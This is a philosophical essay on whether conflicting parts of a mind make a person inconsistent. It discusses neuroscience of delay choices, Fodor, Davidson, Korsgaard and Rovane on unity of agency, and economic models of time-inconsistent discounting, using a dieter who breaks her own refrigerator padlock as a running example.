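The best-known evidence from intact brains concerns patience. McClure and colleagues carried out the first brain-imaging study of choices between earlier and later rewards in 2004, according to *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012). Fourteen people chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Regions associated with the chemical messenger dopamine, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Regions towards the sides of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes were active regardless of the delay, and when these were relatively more active, people tended to choose the larger, later sum. McClure and colleagues concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards. These systems seem much like a module that wants cake and a module that buys the lock.

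Kable and Glimcher challenged this interpretation in 2007. They scanned people (ten, according to *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*) choosing between $20 at once and a larger sum later. They used each person's choices to work out how much a delayed sum was worth to that person. Activity rose and fell with this value in the ventral striatum and other regions that McClure's team had assigned to the impatient system. Because these regions tracked the value of money several months away, they cannot respond only to immediate rewards. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) cites several studies that also found activity tracking the value of later rewards in the striatum and in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

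Kable and Glimcher's design is more convincing because it compares brain activity with what each person valued. But both samples are small, and in 2012 researchers had still not agreed on what each region contributes to such choices. Nor would a single signal prove that there is a single subject, since the signal could register the outcome of a competition between systems.

Even if McClure and colleagues were right about the two systems, the argument would also need each system to have preferences of its own. Cost and fire safety both influence the architect's client, but neither has a preference about buildings. To have a preference, a brain system would have to rank the options itself, and a scan showing that it is more active when money is available today does not establish that.

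Natural selection need not eliminate conflict between the parts of a mind, even though it favours animals that do well as a whole and such conflict seems wasteful. Livnat and Pippenger's *An Optimal Brain Can Be Composed of Conflicting Agents* (2006) analyses mathematical models of decision-making systems that serve a single purpose but can do only a limited amount of computation. It proves that the best possible system within such a limit can consist of parts that behave as if each had its own goal, and that these goals can conflict.

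For example, an animal may have to decide when to stop eating and run. Ideally, it would weigh its hunger, the quality of the food and the distance of every predator together. If its brain is too small for that, it might do better with one simple circuit that pushes it to eat when it is hungry and another that pushes it to run when it hears a noise, with the stronger push winning. Although the eating circuit ignores predators and the running circuit ignores food, the pair could keep the animal alive longer than any other arrangement of the same size.

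The proof shows that conflicting parts need not be a design fault. It does not show that human brains have them, and it does not support the view that nothing exists besides the parts. To call a system the best possible, we have to judge its decisions as a whole, by a purpose that may differ from the goal of any part. For an animal, that purpose might be survival, whether or not the animal itself prefers survival to anything else. The whole formed by conflicting parts can therefore be a bad decision-maker as well as a good one.

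### Fodor's objection

Fodor reviewed Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books in 2011 and argued that it explains away too much. On his reading, Kurzban holds that nobody believes both P and not-P because there is no "me" to believe them, only one module that believes P and another that believes not-P. But the same reasoning seems to imply that nobody believes both P and Q, when people who believe P and also believe Q usually believe "P and Q" and act on it.

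A woman who believes that the bakery shuts at six and that it is now ten to six will hurry. Neither belief alone would make her hurry, so if each were held by a different module and nothing connected the two, she would not hurry. Preferences work the same way. If Jill prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, we expect her to prefer tea to juice. But if one part of her held the first preference and another part held the second, she would have no more reason to prefer tea to juice than two strangers who each held one of those preferences. So an argument that clears people of inconsistency by dividing their preferences among parts also implies that they can't be consistent.

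Fodor concludes that the mind has an executive, which finds P and Q among a person's beliefs and adds "P and Q" to them. He thinks we need an executive to explain why people so often reason well and act successfully, at least when a lot is at stake. He also rejects Kurzban's account of why our tastes depend on the circumstances. Someone may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not along with tea. Kurzban thinks that modules which switch on and off explain this more simply than a long list of preferences does. Fodor answers that every item on the list will then need its own module, so the explanation is no simpler. Herb's three parts, one for each pair of shares, have the same weakness.

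Kurzban's best reply would be that modules can pass information to one another without anybody being in charge. His publicity describes them as interacting systems, and he says that many modules supply the conscious ones with what they need. The woman's beliefs about the bakery could be combined in a module that plans errands, while other beliefs of hers are never combined. This would explain why people combine beliefs well in some matters and badly in others, which is harder to explain with an executive that is supposed to see everything. It would also show that Fodor is too quick to infer a self that has all the beliefs from the need for something that combines them.

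However, accepting this reply means giving up most of the original argument. Anything that can hold both P and Q can also hold both P and not-P, which would make it inconsistent. The argument then applies only to conflicts between attitudes that never come together. In many of the conflicts that trouble people, the attitudes do come together. Ash, for example, can want ice cream, think about gaining weight and compare the two outside the shop. The refrigerator lock is a less clear case. Whoever buys it must expect to want food at midnight, so some information has passed from one part to another. But the part that buys the lock may predict the craving without sharing it, just as someone might lock up food because of a greedy flatmate.

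### The comparison with beliefs

The commenter who proposed the averaging rule for desires made a related objection to *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*. The commenter argued that replacing "preferences" with "beliefs" in Eld's remark leaves the reasoning unchanged and leads to the absurd result that beliefs can't be irrational. The commenter accepted that the brain has parts and suggested, not entirely seriously, that the stupid cerebellum wants to procrastinate while the smart cortex does not, but didn't consider this an excuse.

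A club treasurer might believe that the club has £400 whenever he is planning the summer party, and that it has £100 whenever he is looking at the bank statement. Nobody would deny that his beliefs are inconsistent on the grounds that one belongs to the party planner in him and the other to the bookkeeper. If dividing the mind does not remove the inconsistency in his beliefs, it is hard to see why it should remove the inconsistency in someone's conflicting preferences.

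Kurzban thinks modules hold beliefs too, so he could accept the result the commenter finds absurd, but he would then have to face Fodor's objection. Eld's better answer is that wants are felt, not asserted. At least one of the treasurer's beliefs is false, whether he holds both or different parts of him hold each one. Conflicting wants, like the farmer's for rain and a dry day, involve no such error, so replacing "preferences" with "beliefs" does change the reasoning.

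The commenter objected to calling wants feelings, because people can feel happy without being happy about anything, whereas a desire, like a belief, is always about something. That is a fair objection to the word "feeling", but it does not restore the comparison between wants and beliefs, since a person can want something to be true without claiming that it is. Eld also admits that false beliefs often influence what people want. In such cases, a critic can correct the belief and see whether the person still wants the same thing.

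Eld's answer works equally well for a mind with no parts, so the argument about divided minds is unnecessary for wants. The answer also fails to defend that argument for preferences in the strict sense. A treasurer who ranks a summer party above a new roof, the roof above a new piano, and the piano above the party has not asserted anything false either, but no choice among the three can satisfy all of these rankings.

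### The weakest step

The requirement that one subject must hold all the preferences is hard to dispute, because without it any two people with different tastes would together count as inconsistent. The claim that different parts hold the conflicting preferences is more doubtful. It may be true of some split-brain patients, but in healthy people the evidence mostly shows competing processes, and nobody has shown that each process has preferences of its own.

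The claim that nothing besides the parts holds all the preferences is the weakest step, even if the evidence for separate parts is excellent. It treats the whole as if it had to be another part. Fodor and Kurzban both encourage this mistake, since Fodor insists that somebody in the head is in charge, and Kurzban looks for that person and finds only modules. But a choir isn't an extra singer, and it can be out of tune even when every singer matches her own instrument perfectly, if half of them tune to an organ and the other half to a slightly flat piano. In the same way, a person could have inconsistent preferences without having a manager inside who holds them.

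Not every collection of parts holds preferences. Two diners at different tables don't hold any as a pair, and whether a person's parts hold any together depends on what makes parts into one agent. If no one is in charge of the parts, it doesn't follow that they hold none. Eld can't assume that they hold none either, because the essay urges readers to accept what they want and then work out which actions would balance all their short-term and long-term preferences, and this advice is addressed to someone who has both kinds.

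The defence is strongest when the parts share no information and never have to agree on an action. TJ may come close to this when she denies feeling the object in her left hand. Ash does not, because Ash knows about both the ice cream and the weight, and cannot both enter the shop and walk past it.

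## Testing whether the parts make up one agent

A surgeon has told Irene to lose weight before a knee operation. At ten one evening she padlocks her refrigerator and gives the key to her sister, who lives downstairs. At midnight she breaks the padlock with a hammer, even though she thinks it would be better to go back to bed, and eats half a cheesecake.

Kurzban would attribute the lock and the hammer to different modules. In *First Person Plural*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2008) similarly describes a dieter and a cake eater who share one head. For most of the day, the dieter's strength is five on a scale of one to ten and the cake eater's is two. As the cake gets closer, the cake eater's strength rises to six and the cake eater takes over. A dieter who expects this can act in advance, like the women who phone hotels to demand a room with an empty minibar.

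On this description, the dieter in Irene prefers a night without food to a midnight meal, and the eater prefers the meal. Neither preference is flawed. Irene is inconsistent only if the two parts make up one agent that holds both preferences, and it isn't obvious how one agent could, since no single ranking can contain both.

### Two maps of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described a similar puzzle about his own beliefs. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

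Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a person would behave. If someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. If someone asks him on the train, he points along the track. In both places he thinks that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to get to the other. He acts like a man with two maps of Princeton, each showing a possible town, who uses one on the street and the other on the train. He never acts as if he thought the town had an impossible shape, and it is hard to say what acting that way would involve. Lewis concluded that his own beliefs came in fragments. Each fragment was consistent, and the disagreements between them were "the inconsistencies of the corpus taken as a whole".

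We can describe Irene in the same way. She has two rankings that conflict with each other, and each governs what she does in some circumstances. This description doesn't require a single impossible ranking in her head, or a manager who holds it.

Egan warns that this kind of description can become too easy. If we can give a person a new preference ranking for each thing they do, we can fit any behaviour without explaining it. Dividing the person into a dieter and an eater is therefore useful only if the same two rankings also account for what they do on other nights and with other temptations.

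Egan discusses beliefs and calls desires "a different can of worms". Irene's case differs from Lewis's in two ways. First, Lewis could have used a compass to find out which map was wrong and thrown it away, but Irene has no instrument for finding out which of her rankings to discard. Second, Lewis had apparently never compared his maps. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity but hadn't applied that knowledge, and felt foolish when nothing happened. Irene makes no such discovery, because she already had the diet in mind when she picked up the hammer.

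Lewis also assumed that both maps were his. In a note, Egan asks how fragmented a subject can be and still be a single subject, and imagines a body that one agent controls by day and another by night. The description in terms of fragments fits that body as well as it fits Irene, so we need another way to tell the two cases apart.

### Three judges

Groups are a useful comparison because their members are clearly separate agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have attitudes of its own. One of their examples is a panel of judges. As the philosopher Carol Rovane describes it in general terms in *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014), most of the judges accept A and most accept B, but most reject C, even though A and B together entail C.

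Suppose the defendant in a contract dispute owes damages if he had a valid contract and broke it, and not otherwise. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority positions contradict the law that all three accept. Whether the court has contradicted itself depends on what the votes are for. If a journalist had collected these opinions informally, the inconsistency wouldn't be the court's. But if the court issues them as its findings, the claimant can complain that the court has contradicted itself, although no judge has. The court could avoid this by voting on only the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third, but it would then award damages that two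 of its three judges think the defendant doesn't owe.

As Rovane explains, List and Pettit are impressed that many groups control their behaviour to pursue goals, and discuss those goals and the reasons for them with other agents. Irene does both. When she told her sister why she was handing over the key, she was speaking for herself, not for a part of her that wanted to diet. If her sister later says, "But you told me you'd stopped," she is talking to the right person. By this standard Irene has a position on midnight meals, and she acted against it at midnight.

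The comparison is limited because a court has rules about which of its judges' actions count toward its findings, while we have no equally definite way to tell which of Irene's impulses express her preferences. The court example shows that a whole can be inconsistent when its parts are not, but it doesn't show that a craving counts toward a person's preferences.

### Enough division and enough unity

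The philosopher Donald Davidson thought irrationality requires a mind to be both divided and unified. His essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982; also in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004) uses an example from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path.

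Davidson adds that the man thinks the journey isn't worth the time and trouble. The man is inconsistent because he accepts that he ought to do whatever he judges best, everything considered, and doesn't do it. Having reasons on both sides would not be enough to make him inconsistent, since almost everyone has them. His wish to move the branch influenced him twice. It was first a reason for going back, outweighed by his reasons against. It then made him ignore his own principle, though it gave him no reason to reject that principle.

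So one mental state has caused something without being a reason for it. This is ordinary between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your craving to see the flower but gives you no reason for it, and you may not know about my wish. Davidson infers that a mind in which this can happen must have semi-independent parts, each more consistent than the whole. He thinks of these parts as "overlapping territories" that can share beliefs and desires, not as little people, and he draws the boundary between them wherever reasons stop connecting one mental state to another.

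But the mind can't be too divided, because a thought can have its particular content only alongside many other thoughts. Nobody can think that a piece of ice is melting without believing many things about water, cold and solidity. We have to find people mostly consistent to interpret what they do as thinking and wanting at all, and we can identify a lapse only against that background.

Irene passes Davidson's test easily. She judged that she should go to bed, she accepts that she should act on her judgement, and her hunger made her ignore it. The part of her that wants to diet and the part that wants to eat both know where the hammer is, what a padlock is for and whose knee needs the operation. This shared knowledge makes their conflict a conflict within one agent, Irene.

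She can't plead that an alien force moved her arm, because fetching a hammer and aiming it at a padlock are intentional acts. Davidson gives the example of Medea, who begs her own hand not to murder her children, and says that people in Medea's position don't act intentionally. Aristotle's suggestion that weak-willed people lose touch with something they know doesn't help her either, because she remembers the diet.

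Locking the refrigerator resembles breaking the lock in that both involve a mental cause that isn't a reason for what it causes. Davidson admits that such a cause need not be irrational, and his most interesting example is self-improvement. People who try to change a desire draw on considerations outside that desire, which itself contains no reason for the change. Irene's padlock likewise doesn't show that food is less attractive. It just keeps her from the cheesecake when she is hungry. But using the hammer went against her own principle, which she had been following when she bought the lock.

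Masako Ota (2005) calls Davidson's solution hopeless because it seems inconsistent with his holism, the view that the content of each attitude depends on the others. Ota would explain irrationality by its motives, without partitioning the mind. Davidson saw the tension and answered that it is a matter of degree. His answer seems adequate for Irene, whose parts overlap almost completely, but it is less helpful for deeply divided minds because he doesn't say how much overlap is enough.

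### One body and one life

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that people are single agents because they have to act. She was replying to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard asks what makes someone one person even at a single moment. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, your body would try to do two things at once and neither half would get its way. Korsgaard mentions a split-brain patient who reached out to hug his wife with one hand and tried to push her away with the other. Because the halves share one body, they must settle their differences somehow.

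Korsgaard adds that people who deliberate regard themselves as choosing among their desires, rather than waiting to see which one wins, so they need a way of choosing that they can regard as their own. She compares this to the difference between a nation and a state. A nation is a people with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state by adopting ways to resolve conflicts, make decisions and plan for the future. It can then act, even though no extra entity has come into being.

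The dieter and the eater share one body, but they don't compete for control of it, because the dieter acts at ten and the eater at midnight. Korsgaard recognizes that a single body might contain a series of agents, each unified while it is in charge. She answers that most of what people care about takes time, including careers, friendships and looking after their health, so the agent in charge now needs the cooperation of later ones. The dieter, for example, gains nothing from a diet that ends at midnight. The eater seems to need less cooperation, since eating cheesecake takes ten minutes, but someone has to earn the money and buy the cheesecake. In any case, Korsgaard thinks that even a trivial choice extends some way into the chooser's future.

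This makes a good case that Irene needs to settle the matter, but she may still not have settled it. Flatmates who share a kitchen need an agreement about the washing-up, and many never reach one. If Irene's parts are like a nation that has not yet formed a state, she has failed to adopt a policy on midnight meals, which is different from adopting two contradictory ones. Korsgaard can reply that when Irene wonders what to do about her eating, she already treats the choice between the hunger and the diet as hers to make. That is plausible for Irene, who was still weighing them with the hammer in her hand, but it would be less plausible for someone who never wondered what to do.

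### A commitment to being one

In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) argued that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a point of view. She does not think a shared body is what counts. In a later article, she explains that agents with this commitment aim to decide what would be best in light of everything they think. They therefore try to resolve conflicts among their attitudes, identify their options and work out what their thoughts together imply. They often fail, but weak-willed people are still agents because their commitment gives them and others a standard for criticizing what they did.

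Such a commitment need not cover exactly one human being. Rovane describes her philosophy department's review of its PhD requirements. She personally favoured requiring only the dissertation. If the members had simply voted, they might have chosen an incoherent set of requirements, or had no common reason for them. To deliberate as a department, they had to pool everyone's considerations, including ones that a particular member would have set aside, and work out what followed from all of them. Rovane says that when she helps with this, part of the thinking in her brain belongs to the department and not to her.

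She also thinks that one human being can contain more than one agent. Her example is a girl who lives in a very traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. The girl may deliberate from one point of view at home and from another at school, even if the two points of view share many beliefs and desires. We would find this out by engaging with the girl, for instance by asking for her reasons in each place.

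If Irene winces at the broken padlock at breakfast, apologizes to her sister and buys a stronger lock, she is treating the midnight meal as her own failure. By Rovane's test, that makes her one agent with inconsistent preferences. Bloom, who likes the idea of several selves, concedes that people feel guilt and shame after doing something terrible, not anger at some other person.

Suppose instead that Irene at midnight denies ever having agreed to a diet. She keeps a spare hammer and has a cheesecake delivered every Thursday, because she thinks midnight is the only good part of the day and wants to keep it good. She is willing to discuss all this with other people. The daytime Irene carries on with the diet and takes no responsibility for what happens at night. Rovane could now count two agents, neither of whom is inconsistent. A craving alone would not be enough to make the midnight Irene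 a separate agent. Rovane describes people who always act on their current impulse as wantons, who don't deliberate at all, and Bloom's cake eater sounds like one of them.

The accounts disagree about this altered case. Davidson would find no weakness of will at midnight, because Irene does what she judges best at the time, though he would still see a single mind if she held most of the same beliefs day and night. Korsgaard would see something like two governments claiming the same territory, with an urgent need to become one. List and Pettit, as Rovane reads them, hold that human beings are natural persons who remain individual agents whatever groups they join, so they would presumably count one Irene. Rovane thinks this view is mistaken. She argues that if unity among several people takes effort, so does unity within one person, and that nature doesn't guarantee either kind.

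### Severe dissociation

The altered case resembles dissociative identity disorder, which psychiatrists used to call multiple personality disorder. According to Bloom, reported cases rose sharply in the 1980s, and some psychologists blame therapists who inadvertently persuaded patients to create new selves. One woman received a settlement of more than $2 million after alleging that her therapist had convinced her that she had over 120 personalities.

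Bloom nevertheless thinks that some people really shift between selves. In one study, women with the diagnosis who claimed they could switch at will listened to recordings in a brain scanner. When a recording described a woman's own trauma, regions involved in autobiographical memory became active only if she was in the self that had lived through it. This is evidence about which memories each self can access, but it doesn't show that each self has its own ranking of options, which a conflict of preferences requires.

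Suppose, though, that Irene ate the cheesecake while in another identity and woke up with no idea who had broken the lock. Davidson's account then gives less reason to call her inconsistent. If she had no access to her judgement about the diet at midnight, nobody acted against it, and her behaviour might make more sense as that of two mostly consistent people than of one chaotic person. But the two identities would still share a language and much ordinary knowledge, so his account doesn't clearly settle the case.

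Korsgaard's account gives reasons both for and against treating Irene's identities as one agent. They share a body, so they still need a common way of deciding what to do. But Korsgaard also thinks that people can survive drastic changes in themselves if they bring the changes about, and that changes wholly imposed from outside threaten their identity. A switch that Irene neither chose nor remembers looks more like an imposed change than one she brought about.

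According to a Metapsychology review of *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane thinks a human being contains several persons when parts of it pursue their own unifying projects and are each committed to the norms of rationality. Amnesia between the parts doesn't settle whether they meet this test. The schoolgirl presumably remembers her home while she is at school, and an identity that appeared only to eat cheesecake would have no unifying project, even if the rest of Irene knew nothing about it.

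### Whether the tests beg the question

Davidson and Rovane both make some kind of consistency part of what it is to be an agent. A sceptic could object that this settles the question by definition, since an inconsistent agent would be as impossible as a married bachelor. Whenever we found a serious conflict, we would have to conclude that we had found two agents, and nobody could ever be guilty of inconsistency. That would bring back the excuse that any conflict proves a division.

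Neither Rovane nor Davidson requires an agent to be fully consistent. Rovane requires a commitment, which an agent can have and fail to live up to. A chess player who loses was still playing chess, because she was trying to win, unlike a toddler who pushes the pieces around. Davidson requires a mostly consistent background, which leaves room for lapses. In "Incoherence and Irrationality", another essay in the same collection, he imagines a man who comes to believe on slender evidence that his neighbour has stolen his rake. If the man thinks the evidence is good enough, he may be wrong but isn't inconsistent. He is irrational if he thinks the evidence against the theft is stronger, accepts that he should go by all the evidence, and believes in the theft anyway, because he is then violating a standard he shares with his critic.

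The reply succeeds, but it makes the charge depend on what the accused person accepts. Davidson says that people who don't think they ought to act on their best judgement are not irrational by their own standards when they ignore it. So a critic needs evidence of the commitment besides consistent behaviour, or the charge will again follow from the definition alone. Irene provides some evidence by apologizing and buying another padlock. She could disown the commitment, but then her sister would have no reason to keep the key, because she would not be helping anyone carry out a decision.

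We could also leave unity out of the definition of an agent and treat it as something worth having. Piper takes a similar approach in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*. Phoebe has resolved to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital, but when the time comes, paying for a limousine would be less of a burden to her overall. Piper argues that Phoebe still has a reason to drive him, because keeping to her resolve preserves a unified and coherent self, which is good in its own right. Irene could then be an agent whose parts fit together badly, with a reason to make them fit better. But other reasons could outweigh that one. Her inconsistency would be a misfortune, like her bad knee, and she might sensibly decide to live with it if fixing it would leave her worse off.

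## When the parts are the same person at different times

Irene's dieter and eater are in charge at different hours, so we could leave out modules and treat Irene at ten o'clock and Irene at midnight as the parts. We don't need a brain scan to show that these parts are distinct. Economists have studied this kind of division since the 1950s, usually in choices about money rather than food.

### How a reward gains value up close

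Suppose a man multiplies the value of every future reward by 0.7, however distant it is, and counts a reward he can have today in full. On day 1 he compares a reward of 100 on day 10 with a reward of 120 on day 11. Both are in the future, so they are worth 70 and 84 to him, and he plans to wait for the 120. On day 10 the 100 is available immediately and worth 100 to him, while the 120 is still worth 84, so he takes the 100. His preference has reversed, although he has learned nothing new and has followed the same rule throughout.

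Impatience alone doesn't cause this. A woman who multiplies a reward's value by 0.7 for *each day* of delay is far more impatient than the man. She values the offers at about 4.0 and 3.4 on day 1, and at 100 and 84 on day 10. She prefers the 100 on both days because an extra day always lowers a reward's value by 30%. For the man, an extra day lowers the value by 30% only when the earlier reward is available today.

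Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which ways of discounting are safe. Let λ(t) be the weight that someone gives to an enjoyment t days away. Strotz proved that people who reconsider their plans will always stick to them only if, for some fixed number k:

λ(t) = k^t

With these weights, the relative importance of two dates stays the same as they approach. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same whether the person judges it in 1956 or in 1957, so the decision made in 1956 still looks right a year later. With any other weights, the person will later want to change some plans.

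The rule lets people care more about some dates than others. Strotz might especially look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. Inconsistency comes only from the extra weight he gives the date because it is near.

### Strotz's series of selves

Some people never notice that they keep abandoning their plans. Strotz called them spendthrifts, and later economists call them naive. People who do notice, whom later economists call sophisticated, can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will keep.

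On day 1, the man with the two offers prefers any amount above 100 on day 11 to 100 on day 10, so he would give up almost 20 of the 120 to bind himself to waiting. Strotz saw the same motive in people who join Christmas savings clubs despite the poor interest. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, because that uncertainty makes it valuable to keep their options open.

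The other strategy can have surprising results. Suppose the man also has a third offer, of 145 on day 12. His valuations are then:

| Seen from | 100 on day 10 | 120 on day 11 | 145 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 9 or earlier | 70 | 84 | 101.5 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 84 | 101.5 |
| Day 11 | no longer available | 120 | 101.5 |

If he is naive, he turns down the 100 on day 10 because he intends to wait for the 145, but on day 11 he changes his mind and takes the 120. If he is sophisticated, he realizes on day 10 that he won't hold out for the 145. Waiting would get him only the 120, which is worth 84 to him that day, so he takes the 100. His foresight leaves him better off by his valuations on day 10, but worse off by those on day 1, when he valued the 100 at 70 and the 120 at 84.

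Strotz thought it was not obviously irrational for a person's preferences to conflict over time, provided the person takes the conflict into account. He wrote that a man who drops yesterday's plan is "a different person with a new discount function". He compared such a man to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the income from an estate, then dies, and the next takes over. The family's decisions may change course repeatedly even though each brother's own wishes stay consistent.

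The man follows one rule from beginning to end, but this doesn't make his selves agree, nor does it show that they are separate people. Two brothers who both follow the rule "favour myself" will disagree about the money. Similarly, the man's rule is to favour today, and he applies it on different days.

### Adding patience to impatience

Strotz's selves take turns. Reversals can also happen when two parts are present all along, decide everything together and never change their minds. Suppose a patient part multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each period of delay, and an impatient part multiplies it by 0.3. Both discount at a constant rate, so each is consistent by Strotz's standard. The whole adds their values with equal weight:

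| | 10 now | 15 next period | 10 in five periods | 15 in six periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient part | 10 | 13.5 | 5.905 | 7.972 |
| Impatient part | 10 | 4.5 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sum | 20 | 18 | 5.93 | 7.98 |

In both cases, the patient part wants the 15 and the impatient part wants the 10. When the 10 is available now, the impatient part cares enough to win. When the choice is five periods away, the impatient part hardly cares about either reward, so the patient part wins. The whole therefore plans to wait for the 15 but takes the 10 once it is available.

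*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives a similar example about a household and proves that it is typical. If parts value consumption in the same way but discount it at different constant rates, any weighted sum of their values will favour the present in this way. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists had already used to describe how animals choose between sooner and later rewards.

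Adding is only one way to combine preferences, but Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers every method that gives the whole a smooth utility function. In the simplest case, it makes these assumptions:

- Each part has a smooth utility function and a constant discount factor, and no two parts have the same factor.
- All the parts judge the same stream of consumption. (The proof uses five periods, and the result fails if there are only two.)
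- If every part prefers one stream to another, so does the whole.
- The whole's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start one period later, with the same consumption put in front of them. Nor does it depend on what happens in periods when the streams are identical.

Under these conditions, the whole must have exactly the same preferences as one of its parts. Jackson and Yariv call that part a dictator, even if it doesn't control the other parts.

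A compromise fails because it can go against all the parts at once. Jackson and Yariv imagine one part that cares only about the first period, with a discount factor of 0, and another that cares equally about every period, with a factor of 1. The obvious compromise is a factor of ½. With figures filled in, three streams of consumption over three periods have these values:

| Discount factor | 10, 10, 10 | 11, 4, 16 | 12, 4, 13 |
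|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| ½ | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

Both of the original parts prefer 11, 4, 16 to the steady stream of tens, but the compromise prefers the tens. If the compromise votes as a third part, the majority preferences form a cycle. One majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to the tens, a second prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16, and a third prefers the tens to 12, 4, 13.

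Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, conclude that anyone who embodies several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this treats two requirements as one. The first is that a plan that is best today should still be best tomorrow. The second, time invariance, is that the whole should rank what lies ahead in the same way whatever today's date is. They show that a whole can stick to its plans without a dictator if it gives up time invariance and lets the influence of its parts change.

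To keep to its plan, the whole must multiply each part's weight by that part's discount factor every period. If the patient and impatient parts start with equal weights, after five periods their weights are 0.590 and 0.002. The patient part then has more than 99% of the influence, so the whole waits for the 15 as planned.

Millner and Heal defend this arrangement with a story about identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent her share much faster than Bertha. A planner who again gave the sisters equal weight would now want to move money from Bertha to Ada, but one who stood by the original division would not.

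It seems fair that Ada's claims should shrink, since she has already had her fun. But Irene's eater doesn't have a fixed number of midnight meals to use up, and she may be as hungry in the sixth week of the diet as in the first. So Jackson and Yariv are wrong to say that a divided person *must* be inconsistent. Their theorem does show that someone whose parts differ in patience and all have some say can be consistent only if the impatient parts lose influence over the years, which cravings seldom do.

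Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which 60 people in Los Angeles each chose payments for groups of three other people. The researchers assigned the group's members different discount factors and converted delayed rewards into smaller payments, so nobody had to wait. In one choice, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the options were 105 now or 160 one period later. The first option paid both members 105, while the second paid them 32 and 144. When both options were moved back by a period, the first paid them 21 and 95, and the second paid them 6 and 130. The third member received 80 in every case.

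More than a third of participants chose the earlier reward in the first case and the later one in the second. On the full set of such choices, 75% favoured the present and only one person out of 60 was consistent. Yet they had no temptation to resist. Anyone who wanted the largest total would choose 210 over 176 in the first case (leaving out the third member) and 136 over 116 in the second. Most participants saw only the payments, so they could not have known the second choice was a delayed version of the first. Separate groups who did see the delays and discount factors chose in much the same way.

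The experiment shows that reasonable people easily produce a reversal when they try to be fair to others who differ in patience. It doesn't show that a mind adds up the wishes of its parts the way these participants added up payments. A reversal also doesn't prove that someone has parts, since the man who multiplied by 0.7 had a single rule. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, even argue that anyone who takes account of their overall well-being in all future periods, including their feelings then about what is still to come, must be inconsistent over time.

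### Planners, doers and bargains

In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that a person consists of one planner and a long series of doers. Each doer is in charge for a single period and cares only about that period, while the planner cares about all of them. The planner can make indulgence less pleasant, for instance through guilt, or take the tempting option away. On day 10, the doer wants the 100 and the planner wants the 120, and neither has inconsistent preferences. The person may still act against the planner's plan, as a firm may act against its owner's wishes when its managers ignore them.

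Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 dual-self model also has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who care only about the present. Here the long-run self can always control what the short-run selves do, but restraining them reduces its payoff. Suppose it doesn't discount the future at all, and that resisting the 100 on day 10 reduces its payoff by 30. Waiting for the 120 is then worth only 90, so it lets the short-run self take the 100. If it could remove the 100 beforehand, there would be nothing to resist, and waiting would be worth the full 120.

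The long-run self has therefore not changed its mind between day 1 and day 10. On both days its ranking, from best to worst, is the 120 without temptation, the 100, and the 120 with temptation. An observer who describes both the first and the last as "waiting" will see a reversal, but they are different options, just as staying at home became a different option for Maurice once it involved cowardice. On this account, Irene's padlock and her midnight meal can both fit one consistent ranking, in which a quiet night comes first, cheesecake second and a night of fighting off hunger last. She would be consistent if she ate the cheesecake because holding out seemed worse. But at midnight she thought it would be better to go back to bed, and this model cannot account for that thought.

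The psychiatrist George Ainslie's account has no planner. From the 1970s on, he argued that people naturally discount hyperbolically, and that their successive selves have to bargain with one another because no permanent authority governs them. Although these selves can't sign contracts, they can treat today's choice as a precedent. Suppose the man with the factor of 0.7 expects to face the same choice on two later occasions and believes he will choose then as he does now. Taking the smaller reward every time is worth 100 + 70 + 70 = 240 to him, and waiting every time is worth 84 + 84 + 84 = 252. He now prefers to wait, although he would take the 100 if he faced the choice only once.

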